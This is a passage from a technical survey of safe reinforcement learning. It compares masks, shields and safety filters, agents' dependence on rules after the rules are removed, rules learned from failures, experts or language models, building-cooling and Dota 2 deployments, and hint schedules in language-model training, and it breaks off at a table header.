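How a program enforces a rule can affect learning as much as the rule itself. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of enforcing the same set of safe states: masking, random replacement, and projection, which uses the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

In the experiments, agents trained to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor steady despite random disturbances. The algorithms were TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, an on-policy method, each run with ten random seeds. All three enforcement methods prevented every violation, while the unprotected agents still committed some after their learning had levelled off.

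On the quadrotor, the harder of the two tasks, agents with replacement earned the highest average reward. This is unexpected because random replacement ignores the agent's estimates of which safe action is best. Random replacement may have helped the agents explore, because it spreads their trials over the whole safe range, whereas projection concentrates them at its edge.

The mask was also more restrictive than it needed to be. For continuous commands, it could only shrink the range of actions evenly around its centre. If commands run from −1 to 1 and everything from −1 to 0.2 is safe, the mask would allow only −0.2 to 0.2, which removes two-thirds of the safe range. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this mask than against masking in general.

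Projection did much worse than replacement when the program recorded the proposed action with the reward that followed. Adding a penalty for each intervention gave the best results with both methods. The penalty also reduced the number of interventions, and agents trained with it earned more than the average unprotected agent.

Recording the executed action helped only with projection and lowered the reward with replacement. RIL combines random replacement with recording the executed action, which did poorly here. But two of the five algorithms were versions of PPO, which is less suited to this way of recording, so the average over all five may make the combination look worse than it is for DQN.

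Not all the other comparisons cited in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues favour random replacement. Ceusters and colleagues (2023) got better results in an energy system when they replaced unsafe actions with those of a fixed fail-safe controller. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that masking led to slightly faster learning than projection in autonomous driving. A designer who sees a safety rule slow learning should therefore try enforcing it another way before concluding that the rule is too strict.

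### Rules learned from the agent's own deaths

Writing rules by hand takes time and may be impractical for complicated tasks. In a short test in *Don't do it*, a simple classifier learned to separate safe from unsafe states in Crossroad. A table-based agent guided by the classifier learned about as fast as one with handwritten rules, though the program also needed a model to predict the next state.

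The same researchers later went further. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2023), in *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery*, built a DQN agent that works out rules from its own failures:

1. The program records what surrounded the agent and which action it took whenever it died. It discards patterns that occurred fewer than ten times.
2. A logic program searches for short rules that explain the remaining deaths, such as "if a car is directly above, do not go up".
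3. The program enforces the rules on every action, as in full guidance.
4. During training, it also pushes the network towards a copy of its own policy in which every forbidden action has probability zero.

The last step addresses a problem with RIL, in which the network learns nothing about rejected actions. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because faster learning could come from the overrides, the extra training signal or both.

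The researchers trained the agent on one version of each game, then changed the game. In Crossroad, they altered the cars' speeds and directions in 900 ways. The agent with rules lost little reward and recovered quickly, while ordinary DQN and PPO agents lost much more and mostly failed to recover within 1,000 episodes. The agent with rules also adapted faster in FrozenLake, where it crosses a grid with holes, and on new levels of Super Mario Bros. In the Mario levels, the rules helped it relearn but did not prevent a sharp initial drop in reward.

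If the agent's total reward drops below a threshold, it discards the recorded deaths and starts learning rules again. Mistaken rules can therefore be removed, unlike the self-confirming rules in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, but the agent also throws away correct rules along with outdated ones.

The method is much better suited to saving time than to preventing harm, because the agent has to die the same way about ten times before it can learn a rule against that kind of death. These deaths do little harm in a game, but a robot would need to be given the rules in advance or learn them in a simulator. Like the handwritten rules, these rules are limited to one step of lookahead.

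### Rules copied from an expert

Rules can also be learned from an expert that already behaves safely. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations* (Müller, Böcking and Färber, 2022) used decision trees to derive rules from 15,000 recorded steps from trained agents. One set of rules covered every state. A smaller set kept only rules that applied to more than 0.5% of the recorded states and matched the expert's action in more than 95% of those cases.

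They then imposed the rules on an agent with no training. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the untrained agent scored between 8 and 95 without the rules. With the full set of rules, it matched the expert in many episodes, and its lowest score was about 167. The rules chose an action in every state, so the untrained agent contributed almost nothing to that score.

The RIL tests lacked this comparison, which confirms that a high reward with rules in force can come almost entirely from the rules.

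In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the rules also raised the average reward, but they reproduced the expert's risky behaviour. The expert steered towards the landing pad even from far away. A rule based on this behaviour led the untrained agent to attempt manoeuvres it could not complete, and it crashed. Müller and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations only from critical situations, so that the rules capture how the expert stays safe rather than how it scores points.

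In BipedalWalker, a walking task where even the expert often failed, the rules brought no improvement over the untrained agent alone. The researchers also suspect the task is too complex for such a short list of rules.

They also counted how often an agent obeyed the rules as it learned CartPole. The agent broke them less and less, and eventually its actions agreed with the smaller set about 95% of the time. This supports Zhang and colleagues' remark that some rules become obsolete. The agent's agreement with the full set stayed lower, which shows that an agent can do well without following every rule. Enforcing the full set permanently would have prevented it from using a different but equally good solution.

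### Rules written by language models

More recent work uses language models to write the rules. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a model received a description of an agent, a list of its tools and three sample rules, and wrote new ones. The rules intervened in 95.56% of risky cases, but some were too lax and others too strict. A rule about handling a lighted candle did not check whether the agent was picking one up. Another, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, which would have stopped the agent from watering a houseplant.

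*AIR* (2026) tested such rules without human correction. In every setting, the rules detected more than 80% of the risky incidents in tasks that the agents completed successfully. There were only 70 rules for 1,210 tasks because one rule could often cover a group of similar risks. Some rules were too tailored to the examples, and others were too abstract to apply to a concrete situation.

These percentages describe how well the rules guard agents that already use a trained language model. They do not show how an agent would learn under the same rules, so a 95% detection rate does not mean that the rules would stop 95% of a learning agent's dangerous actions. The damage could be greater during learning. A trained agent may rarely encounter a gap in the rules, but a learning agent explores, and if an unsafe action that the rules miss earns a reward, the agent will learn to repeat it.

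Rules that forbid too much can also keep an agent from learning a task. Under a permanent ban on pouring, an agent could never learn to water plants, but a ban that faded would only delay learning. Qi and colleagues' mask, which also relies on a language model, has no effect in the last fifth of training, so its mistakes cannot restrict the agent permanently. The same schedule would be dangerous for a safety rule, such as one about lighted candles, because the rule would stop restricting the agent before training ended.

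*AutoSpec* (2026) corrects the rules instead of letting them fade. It starts with rules written by experts and compares them with annotated records of an agent's behaviour to find safe behaviour that the rules flagged and unsafe behaviour that they missed. It then proposes changes to the rules and checks them against the records. For a reinforcement learner, the annotations would supply evidence that the agent cannot collect itself. For example, an agent forbidden to pour cannot find out that watering a plant is harmless, but an annotator can mark the blocked attempt as safe.

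## Experiments that remove the rules after training

The agents in the last section mostly earned their scores while rules were correcting their choices, so those scores do not show how much the agents had learned. Researchers can find out by switching the rules off after training. An agent shows dependence on its rule if it behaves well only while the rule is active.

After training, the agent's network no longer changes, so switching off the rule tests what the agent has already learned. If the rule is removed during training instead, the agent can still learn from the actions that the rule used to block, though some of them may do harm. Leaving the rule out of training altogether shows whether it helps agents learn, but not whether an agent trained with it can manage without it.

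### Why an agent may not learn what its rule forbids

When a rule keeps the agent in the three-by-three grid out of the trap throughout training, the agent never directly corrects its estimate of the value of stepping into it. If the untrained network happened to overvalue that step, the agent could take it at the first opportunity once the rule is removed, even after a million episodes without a mistake.

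Methods that adjust action probabilities directly have the same gap. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. The policy assigns each action a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The scores start out equal, and the agent picks the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, training changes the scores in the proportions +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the third action masked, the proportions are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the masked action's score does not change.

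The forbidden action's unchanged score matters once the mask is removed. Suppose three permitted actions and one forbidden action all start with a score of 1, and training raises the best permitted action to 3 and lowers the other two to 0. With the mask, the agent picks the best action 91% of the time. Without it, the agent picks the forbidden action 11% of the time and each of the poor permitted actions 4% of the time, because training lowered their scores but left the forbidden action's score at 1. If there were 100 forbidden actions, the agent would pick one of them 92% of the time.

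Training a neural network on permitted actions can also shift the scores of forbidden ones, because all the actions share most of the network. But the shift may not be in the right direction. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal representations of networks trained with masks. States where an action was allowed and states where it was forbidden had very similar representations, with a correlation of about 0.8. The mask had always excluded the forbidden actions, so training did not push the network to tell these states apart.

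### Removing an action mask

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón used PPO to train agents in a small real-time strategy game where a worker earns points for collecting resources and bringing them back to base. During training, they masked the choice of unit so that the agent could select only units able to take orders. They then tested the trained agents without the mask. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and the results are averages over four random seeds.

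| Map | Return with the mask kept | Return with the mask removed | Invalid unit choices per episode after removal | Best return with penalties instead of a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 81 | 40.0 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 137 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 166 | 1.0 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 151 | 0.5 |

The agents clearly depended on the mask, and mostly depended on it more on larger maps, which have many more invalid choices. On the largest map, only about two of the 576 possible unit choices were valid at any time. Even without their masks, though, these agents earned far more reward than agents trained with penalties instead of a mask. A rule that speeds up training can therefore be worth using even if the agent must later act without it.

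These agents' mistakes did little harm, because an invalid choice only wasted a step and the agent could try again. The same error rate of 151 forbidden moves per episode would be disastrous under a safety rule. In the grid with the trap, for example, the agent would not survive its first forbidden move.

The penalised agents failed in the opposite way. On the 10×10 map, they eventually made no invalid unit choices, but they received almost no reward because they had not learned the task.

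Zabounidis and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor towards a staircase and has to choose "descend" when it gets there. In the corridor, "descend" never works, so an agent without a mask learns to avoid it. Because the network treats the corridor and the staircase similarly, the agent also becomes less likely to descend at the staircase, before it has ever been there. They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of choosing the action on first reaching the staircase is at most

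e^(−K)/n

where n is the number of actions and K grows as training continues. With ten actions and K = 5, the probability is below one in 1,400, compared with one in ten at the start. The proof covers simpler policies than deep networks, but their experiments found the same exponential decline in networks.

Letting the agent experience the consequences of forbidden actions is not always a good remedy, because the agent may learn to avoid those actions even where they are useful. Zabounidis and colleagues instead keep the mask during training and train the network to predict which actions are allowed. At test time, these predictions replace the true mask. The agent then scored 43.2, compared to 43.9 with the true mask, while agents without this extra training did very badly once their masks were removed.

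This agent still depends on a mask, but the mask is learned and is part of the agent. The method also counts catastrophic actions, such as stepping into lava, as invalid, so it could in principle cover safety rules. However, a learned mask makes mistakes, and a small average loss in score could hide a few fatal ones.

### Switching off a safety filter

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents depend on safety filters. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training configuration. The algorithms were PPO (on-policy) and SAC (off-policy). After training, they ran each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

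In the simplest task, the agent had to keep a pendulum within about 57 degrees of upright. In the other two, it had to dock one spacecraft with another, first in two dimensions and then in three. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres from the target to just over 0.2 near it.

The experiments used four filters, which differed in how they checked the agent's command and what they did when it failed the check. An explicit filter checks the command against a set of safe states worked out in advance, while an implicit filter runs a simulation to see whether a backup controller could still keep the system safe. If the command fails, a simplex filter hands control to the backup controller, while an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) makes the smallest change needed to make the command safe.

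The five training configurations were no filter, a penalty for breaking the safety rule but no filter, a filter without a penalty, a filter with a penalty for each override, and a filter that recorded the executed action instead of the proposed one. The table shows the results for PPO agents in two-dimensional docking with the implicit simplex filter.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over the speed limit per episode, filter off |
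|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No filter, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Filter, penalty for overrides | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Filter, executed action recorded | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its return and success rate drop significantly when the filter is off. Agents trained with a filter "sometimes" became dependent, and the result could differ between random seeds of the same configuration.

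The test has a weakness, because the filter helped any agent that drove too fast, including agents that had never trained with it. When the filter was removed, those agents' success rate fell from 73% to 27%, proportionally about the same drop as for agents trained with the filter and no penalty. Comparing only the results with the filter off avoids this problem. Agents trained with the filter and no penalty broke the speed limit on 148 steps per episode, and agents trained with neither did so on 144, so training with the filter had taught them almost nothing about the limit.

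Success rates can also fail to show that an agent depends on its safety filter, since a spacecraft can break the speed limit on the way and still dock at a safe speed. Agents trained with the explicit simplex filter and no penalty docked in 85% of tests with the filter on and 83% with it off, but with it off they broke the speed limit on 155 steps per episode.

### When a penalty for overrides helped

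A penalty for overrides is meant to teach the agent to stay safe by itself. In PPO agents trained with both a filter and a penalty, this worked with some filters but not with others.

| Task and filter | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Overrides per episode, filter on | Steps over the speed limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 88% | 89% | 1 | 1 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
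| 2D, explicit ASIF | 93% | 80% | 199 | 153 |
| 2D, implicit ASIF | 95% | 77% | 205 | 156 |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 94% | 93% | 0 | 1 |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 89% | 92% | 0 | 1 |
| 3D, explicit ASIF | 89% | 89% | 65 | 6 |

The table omits the implicit ASIF filter in three dimensions because the filter prevented docking. Even agents that docked in 80% of tests without it docked in only 3% with it.

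The small penalty for overrides probably explains some of the failures. The agent lost 0.001 points for each override, so it lost 0.2 points if it relied on the filter 200 times, while it gained 1 point for docking. An unfiltered agent with a penalty for speeding lost at least 0.1 points for every step above the limit. A filter that kept the spacecraft below the limit therefore replaced that penalty with one at least a hundred times smaller. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for later work.

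They recommend the explicit simplex filter, which intervenes only at the last moment and leaves the agent more freedom to explore. But the filter may have succeeded partly because it did not fully enforce the speed limit. Agents trained with it but without a penalty had an average return of −22.5 in two-dimensional docking, even with the filter on. Their 242 overrides per episode account for only 0.24 points of that, so the filter must have let the spacecraft go slightly over the limit. Penalised agents trained with this filter may therefore have faced the larger penalty as well. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the two ASIF filters seem to have allowed similar violations.

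Recording the executed action gave the worst results. PPO agents trained this way almost never docked, even with the filter on. On the pendulum, they scored 851 out of 1,000 with the filter and 307 without it, typically failing after about 65 of the 200 steps. PPO is an on-policy method, so it is poorly suited to learning from actions that the filter chose.

### Results for SAC, and unfair comparisons

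Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, but the evidence for this is weak. On the pendulum, SAC agents did equally well with and without the filter, but so did PPO agents in every configuration except the one that recorded executed actions. In the docking tasks, SAC agents docked in at most 11% of tests in any configuration, so their success rate could not have fallen much without the filter. The researchers suggest that SAC did poorly there because the environments' designers had chosen the reward values with PPO in mind.

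The SAC agents' speeding suggests that they had not learned the rule either. In two-dimensional docking, SAC agents trained with the implicit simplex filter and a penalty for overrides broke the speed limit on 341 steps per episode once the filter was off. Agents trained with a penalty for speeding and no filter broke it on 15.

The researchers found that using a penalty without a filter was the most effective way to train an agent that would later have to work without a filter. If the agent also has to stay safe during training, they recommend a filter with a penalty. The ranking is based only on how good the trained agent is and how fast it learned. An agent trained with penalties alone breaks the rule many times while it learns, and in the docking tests the best such agents still broke the speed limit about once per episode.

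They also warn that much of the earlier evidence for safe learning methods came from unfair comparisons. When they tried to replicate published studies with the original code, they found three problems:

- Some studies gave the safe agents an easier range of starting positions.
- Some made ordinary agents continue after a crash, so that those agents also had to learn how to recover from situations that would be hopeless in reality.
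- Some tuned the settings of the safe method but left the ordinary method at its defaults.

After they corrected for these, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They do not name the studies or give figures, so readers cannot check how many studies this applies to. One example, though, is the pendulum, which earlier researchers had used to show the advantage of safe methods. Here an ordinary PPO agent with no filter scored 987, the same as agents trained with a filter.

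### Fading out a shield during training

If the shield is removed while the agent is still learning, the agent can correct its estimates of the forbidden actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) compared sudden and gradual removal on six grid tasks in which the agent cannot see its exact state. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in and blocks any action that could be unsafe in one of them. To build it, the designer needs to know which moves are possible, but not how likely they are.

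The agents learned with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes. The shield was fully active for the first 1,000, then either switched off immediately or applied with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks, counting at most one per episode.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
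| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden removal, the agents broke the rules in almost half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. Agents that never had a shield broke them in 63% of all their episodes, so starting with a shield helped only modestly. With the gradual removal, the agents broke the rules in fewer than 1% of the remaining episodes, and their average reward stayed close to that of permanently shielded agents.

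The fading shield probably worked so well because it let mistakes through a few at a time. When the shield applies 95% of the time, one forbidden choice in 20 gets through, and the large loss it brings makes the agent less likely to repeat it. By the time the shield has gone, the agent makes few such choices. Sudden removal exposes every uncorrected estimate at once. The low count during training is partly due to the shield, which still blocked most forbidden actions early in the fade, so the drop from 502 violations to 5 after training is better evidence that the agents had learned.

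These averages hide large differences in what the shield did in each task:

- In Obstacle, a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it reached the exit after about 47.
- In Evade, where the agent flees from a faster robot, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to only 8%. Most of the actions it blocked had a very low chance of causing a collision.
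- In Avoid, where the agent has to get past patrolling robots, an unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner for a reward of −100. The best possible reward was 991.
- In Refuel, the shield sent a rover back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy. When episodes were very short, an unshielded rover did better because it took the risk and often reached its goal in time.

Fading a shield is least likely to teach the agent anything in a task like Evade. If a forbidden action rarely causes a collision, the agent can take it many times without one, and its estimate of the action's value barely changes. Even an agent with a good estimate may take the action if the reward makes the risk worthwhile. In one Obstacle situation, an unshielded DQN agent gave Q-values of 784 to moving south and 733 to moving west. It went south and hit a trap, although it had learned from many earlier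 crashes.

A shield that fades in this way meets the definition of an acceleration rule, since its enforcement probability falls towards zero. It still forbids the same actions, but it no longer guarantees safety, and the agent learns to avoid danger partly by running into it. Carr and colleagues therefore suggest fading a shield where it is over-cautious and a breach would be "unfortunate but not safety-critical". The Refuel shield might qualify if running out of energy only meant that somebody had to fetch the rover, but for a robot in a kitchen, even 27 accidents during training could be too many. Carr and colleagues also point out that if a trained agent works without its shield, engineers can analyse the network alone when they try to prove that it is safe.

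### Training through a filter or adding it later

If a safety rule will stay on permanently, the agent's dependence on it matters less than whether the agent works well with it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) learns a safety filter alongside the agent and normally trains the agent on the results of its filtered actions. A comparison version left out this step, so the agent did not learn to allow for the filter's corrections. Both versions had the filter on in the final tests.

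| Task | Training | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point along a line | Through the filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Moving a point along a line | Without regard to the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% |
| Driving a car in a circle | Through the filter | 19.2 | 100% |
| Driving a car in a circle | Without regard to the filter | 9.0 | 98.4% |

The car's return fell by more than half, though the results varied widely between the three random seeds. A filter makes the smallest possible change to each command, which may be a poor choice for the rest of the episode. An agent that trains with the filter can learn to account for this.

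The drop in safety has a different explanation, since a perfect filter would have kept every agent safe. The researchers suggest that the agent proposed more unsafe actions, which made a good filter harder to learn. In a separate test, they trained a new agent with a filter that had already been trained. The new agent did almost as well as the original in both tasks, so an agent and its filter do not have to learn together.

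These tests never switch the filter off, so they do not measure dependence on it. But the first task suggests how severe that dependence could be. The point has to stay between −1 and 1, but its reward is highest at −2 and 2. An agent trained through the filter gains reward by moving as close to the edge as it can, and has no reason to stop there by itself. If the filter failed, the agent would probably cross the edge immediately. Oh and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees good results only for the agent and filter together.

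### Strong penalties and unfamiliar conditions

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a much larger penalty for overrides. Their agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a simulated quadrotor, and choose both a command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save computing and communication but are riskier. If the filter predicts that the system will leave its safe range, it substitutes a command from a conventional controller and shortens the interval to the minimum.

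Without the override and its penalty, the agents managed only shorter intervals between commands:

| Task | Average interval with the filter | Average interval without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

These figures seem to come from separate agents trained without the filter, rather than from trained agents that had it removed. They therefore show that the filter and penalty together helped the agents learn, but not that the agents came to depend on the filter. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the override from that of the penalty.

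How often a trained agent triggers the filter is better evidence of whether it depends on the filter. In a three-dimensional quadrotor task, the agent lost 100 points for each override and could earn at most about 50 in a single step. The trained agent never triggered the filter in the reported tests, even when the researchers changed the quadrotor's mass by 30% or disturbed its thrust, so switching off the filter would have made no difference in those tests. Hamilton and colleagues used a penalty that was tiny compared with the reward for docking, and their agents often relied on the filter more than 100 times per episode. Together, the results suggest that a penalty prevents dependence only if it is larger than what the agent can gain from an override, although the tasks differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

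Large penalties may suit some algorithms better than others. Haroon and colleagues found that PPO did far worse than DQN on their pendulum, with a best average interval of about 0.09 seconds compared with 0.397 for DQN. They suggest that off-policy methods such as DQN learn more from rare, heavy penalties because they can store those events and reuse them in training. Hamilton and colleagues had found that PPO benefited more from training with a filter, so neither type of algorithm is better in general.

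Replacing the filter with a penalty also gave mixed results. In the three simpler tasks, Haroon and colleagues trained DQN agents with a penalty that increased whenever the agents broke the safety limit too often. These agents held their commands for 21% to 52% less time than agents with a filter, and on the two-dimensional quadrotor they broke the limit up to 35% of the time. In the three-dimensional task, SAC agents trained the same way matched the filtered agent and never broke the limit.

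An agent that no longer needs its filter in familiar conditions may need it again when conditions change. An agent balancing a pole on a cart triggered the filter on about 0.04% of its steps at the normal mass and on 13.9% when the mass was 30% lower, where it stayed stable with the filter's help. Testing the agent without the filter only at the normal mass would have made the filter seem unnecessary.

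## Rules in industrial control, large game projects and language-model training

Researchers can run a small simulated task hundreds of times with and without a rule. They cannot do this with a working building or a ten-month training run, so people who build large systems mostly choose rules by judgement and report how the whole system performed. These reports can show that a set of rules is workable and how it tends to fail, but not how much each rule contributed. Language-model training is an exception, because several recent papers compare guidance that fades over training with guidance that stays constant.

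### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran the cooling plants of a university and of a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. These plants chill water, which then cools the air in the rooms. Every five minutes the agent chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was higher when the plant used less energy. Each site already had a conventional controller that followed fixed rules.

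The researchers drew up the agent's limits with the facility managers and Trane Technologies, which supplied the building management system. They set 59 limits on the settings and 24 on sensor readings, and enforced the two groups differently.

The program could check limits on settings before acting, so it used an action mask, generating up to 100,000 combinations of settings that all obeyed the 59 limits. Whether a sensor reading stays within its limit, such as 45°F (about 7°C) or below for the supply water, depends on how the plant responds. Ten neural networks predicted the readings for the next 15 minutes, and the program discarded any combination whose average prediction plus one standard deviation went over the limit. For example, it rejected a combination with an average prediction of 44.5°F and a standard deviation of 0.6°F. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest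 predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. It explored 5% of the time, choosing only among combinations that had passed both checks.

Only the limits on settings were guaranteed, not the sensor limits. If prediction errors followed a bell curve and the standard deviation measured them correctly, a combination at the edge of a sensor limit would still break it about 16% of the time. The researchers accepted this because small violations were tolerable. The agent kept to the sensor limits about as often as the conventional controller did.

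Staff could switch the agent off at any time. The conventional controller also took over again if the agent broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or if no combination satisfied all the limits. RIL, by contrast, ignores rules that conflict.

### What the energy savings show

At each site, the agent and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building.

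This is good evidence that the agent as a whole beat the conventional controller, but all of its rules were in force whenever it ran, so the results don't show whether looser limits would have saved 15% or caused a breakdown. The researchers did not test versions with parts removed because the experiments were too short to run each version through a wide range of weather.

The limits on settings were meant to protect the plant, but they also made the computation manageable. The agent had to decide within a minute, and without the limits even a coarse search would have had to cover about 10 million combinations, roughly 100 times as many as with them.

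The main problem was that some rules forbade too much. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never had to write out every limit in advance. Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left the agent with no allowed action. In other cases, the rules stopped the agent from choosing actions that it would otherwise have chosen and that the conventional controller took. The researchers found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and then relaxed the rules with Trane's help. Other designers could make the same comparison wherever an older controller or a human operator already does the job.

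The agent also benefited because the limit applied to the temperature of the supply water rather than to the chiller's setting. The thermometer inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply to 45°F, the maximum allowed. A rule that capped the chiller's setting at 45°F would have made the plant cool the water more than necessary. The limit on supply temperature was more permissive, but it relied on a prediction and on the main thermometer being right.

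The conventional controller's fixed rules caused a different problem. The controller had produced about ten times as much data as the agent, but it nearly always chose the same settings. Networks trained on this data predicted energy use well but ignored the settings, so they were useless for choosing between them. The researchers eventually trained on the agent's own data alone. A permanent safety rule similarly leaves an agent without data on the actions the rule prevents.

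The researchers used handwritten rules throughout to decide how many chillers to run, and left the other settings to the agent. They did this because no chiller could switch on and off more than once every two hours, a limit meant to reduce wear, and the networks' horizon was only 15 minutes.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes this work as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count the cooling of Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source, although Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to the one used there. The two experiments show that permanent limits and useful savings can go together for three months at a time. They do not show whether the limits would still suit the plant after years of wear, and the researchers saw sensors drift and equipment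 change even during the trial.

### Scripts and masks in Dota 2

Permanent rules in a game can exist just for convenience. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that learned to play a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. It trained with PPO for ten months, mostly by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

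The network did not make every decision. Handwritten scripts still controlled four parts of the game:

- which of a hero's abilities to improve next
- which items to buy
- which items to keep ready for use and which to leave in the backpack
- what to do with the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

The program also masked actions that were unavailable, such as a spell that was still recharging or had no valid target nearby. In the games against the champions, this left an average of about eight main actions out of a possible 30. The network could still pick an invalid target for a valid action, but then nothing happened. Such mistakes did little harm, as was also the case for Huang and Ontañón's agents after their mask was removed.

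The scripts were meant to speed up learning, like acceleration rules, but they stayed in place permanently, like safety rules. Berner and colleagues explain that most of them were there for historical reasons. At the start, the network controlled only a few kinds of action, and the team handed over more over time. They believed the agent could have become stronger without the last four scripts, but it had already surpassed human players, so they saw no reason to remove them. An optimal policy was never the goal, and a permanent rule that lowers the best possible performance does little harm if the remaining performance is good enough.

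Removing a script was also risky because the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use the action it had just gained, and so missed the few situations where the action helped. It could also lose, or fail to acquire, other skills that depended on that action. This resembles the staircase problem that Zabounidis and colleagues analysed. RIL's formula lowers P regardless of how well the agent is doing, whereas the Dota 2 team handed decisions to the agent in stages and could watch the results.

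The team tried to keep the network from depending on the exact scripts. During training they randomly varied the order in which heroes bought items and improved abilities, so that the network would also cope with opponents who made other choices. They also showed it which item the script would buy next, much as Alshiekh and colleagues let their agent observe the state of its shield.

No experiment measured how much the four scripts helped or hurt the agent. The team also wrote a program that played the whole game by handwritten rules, and it could beat beginners but not amateurs. It scored about 105 on the team's rating scale, while the version of the agent that beat the champions scored 254. On that scale, a player rated 10 points higher wins about 85% of games. Rules of that quality could not have beaten the champions by themselves, but the four scripts may still have saved the agent months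 of training or made it play worse.

The team did test another form of prior knowledge, the extra rewards that the agent normally earned for things players generally consider good, such as collecting gold and damaging buildings. In a smaller experiment, an agent rewarded only for winning still reached a rating of 155, but it needed far more experience. A similar experiment on the scripts would have shown whether they too mainly saved time. However, the team writes that it settled many details of the system without full tests because each experiment was so expensive.

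### Hints that disappear during training

Language models can learn from much shorter episodes, so comparisons are easier. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model writes several answers to the same problem, and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and writes eight answers per group, all eight will be wrong in 92% of groups. A hint that raises the success rate to 30% would reduce this to 6%.

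A hint can also help too much. If it raised the success rate to 99%, all eight answers would be right in 92% of groups, and the model would again learn nothing from those groups. *AutoScaffold* (2026), in which a second language model watches training and writes the hints, analyzes this effect.

Hints of this kind resemble acceleration rules, since they supply knowledge early and then disappear. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, used scoring checklists as hints. A checklist might award points for explaining the key terms and deduct points for a particular confusion. The model saw part of the checklist before it answered, and the share it saw followed the schedule

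1 / (1 + e^(125·(t − 0.2)))

where t is the fraction of training completed. This share is 99% at t = 0.16, 50% at t = 0.2 and below 1% at t = 0.24, so the hints vanish quickly about a fifth of the way through. Within each group, the program also reduced the share evenly from one answer to the next, so that the last answer never had any help.

*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave each mathematics problem its own schedule of hints. A stronger model picked out the most important steps of the correct solution to use as hints, and the hardest problems started with the most. Each time the model being trained had practised a problem a fixed number of times, the program removed the least important remaining hint. If that number were ten, a problem with three hints would lose the last one after 30 attempts.

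*Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) let the model write its own hints from the correct solution whenever all its answers were wrong. It reduced the weight of the hinted answers in training rather than fading the hints themselves. The weight was proportional to p⁵, capped at 1, where p is the share of unsolved problems among those that were unsolved or solved only some of the time. If the constant of proportionality were 1, the weight would be 0.59 at p = 0.9 and 0.03 at p = 0.5.

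The table gives test scores in per cent. Each row uses a different model and different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study and test | Before training | Trained without hints | Constant guidance | Fading guidance |
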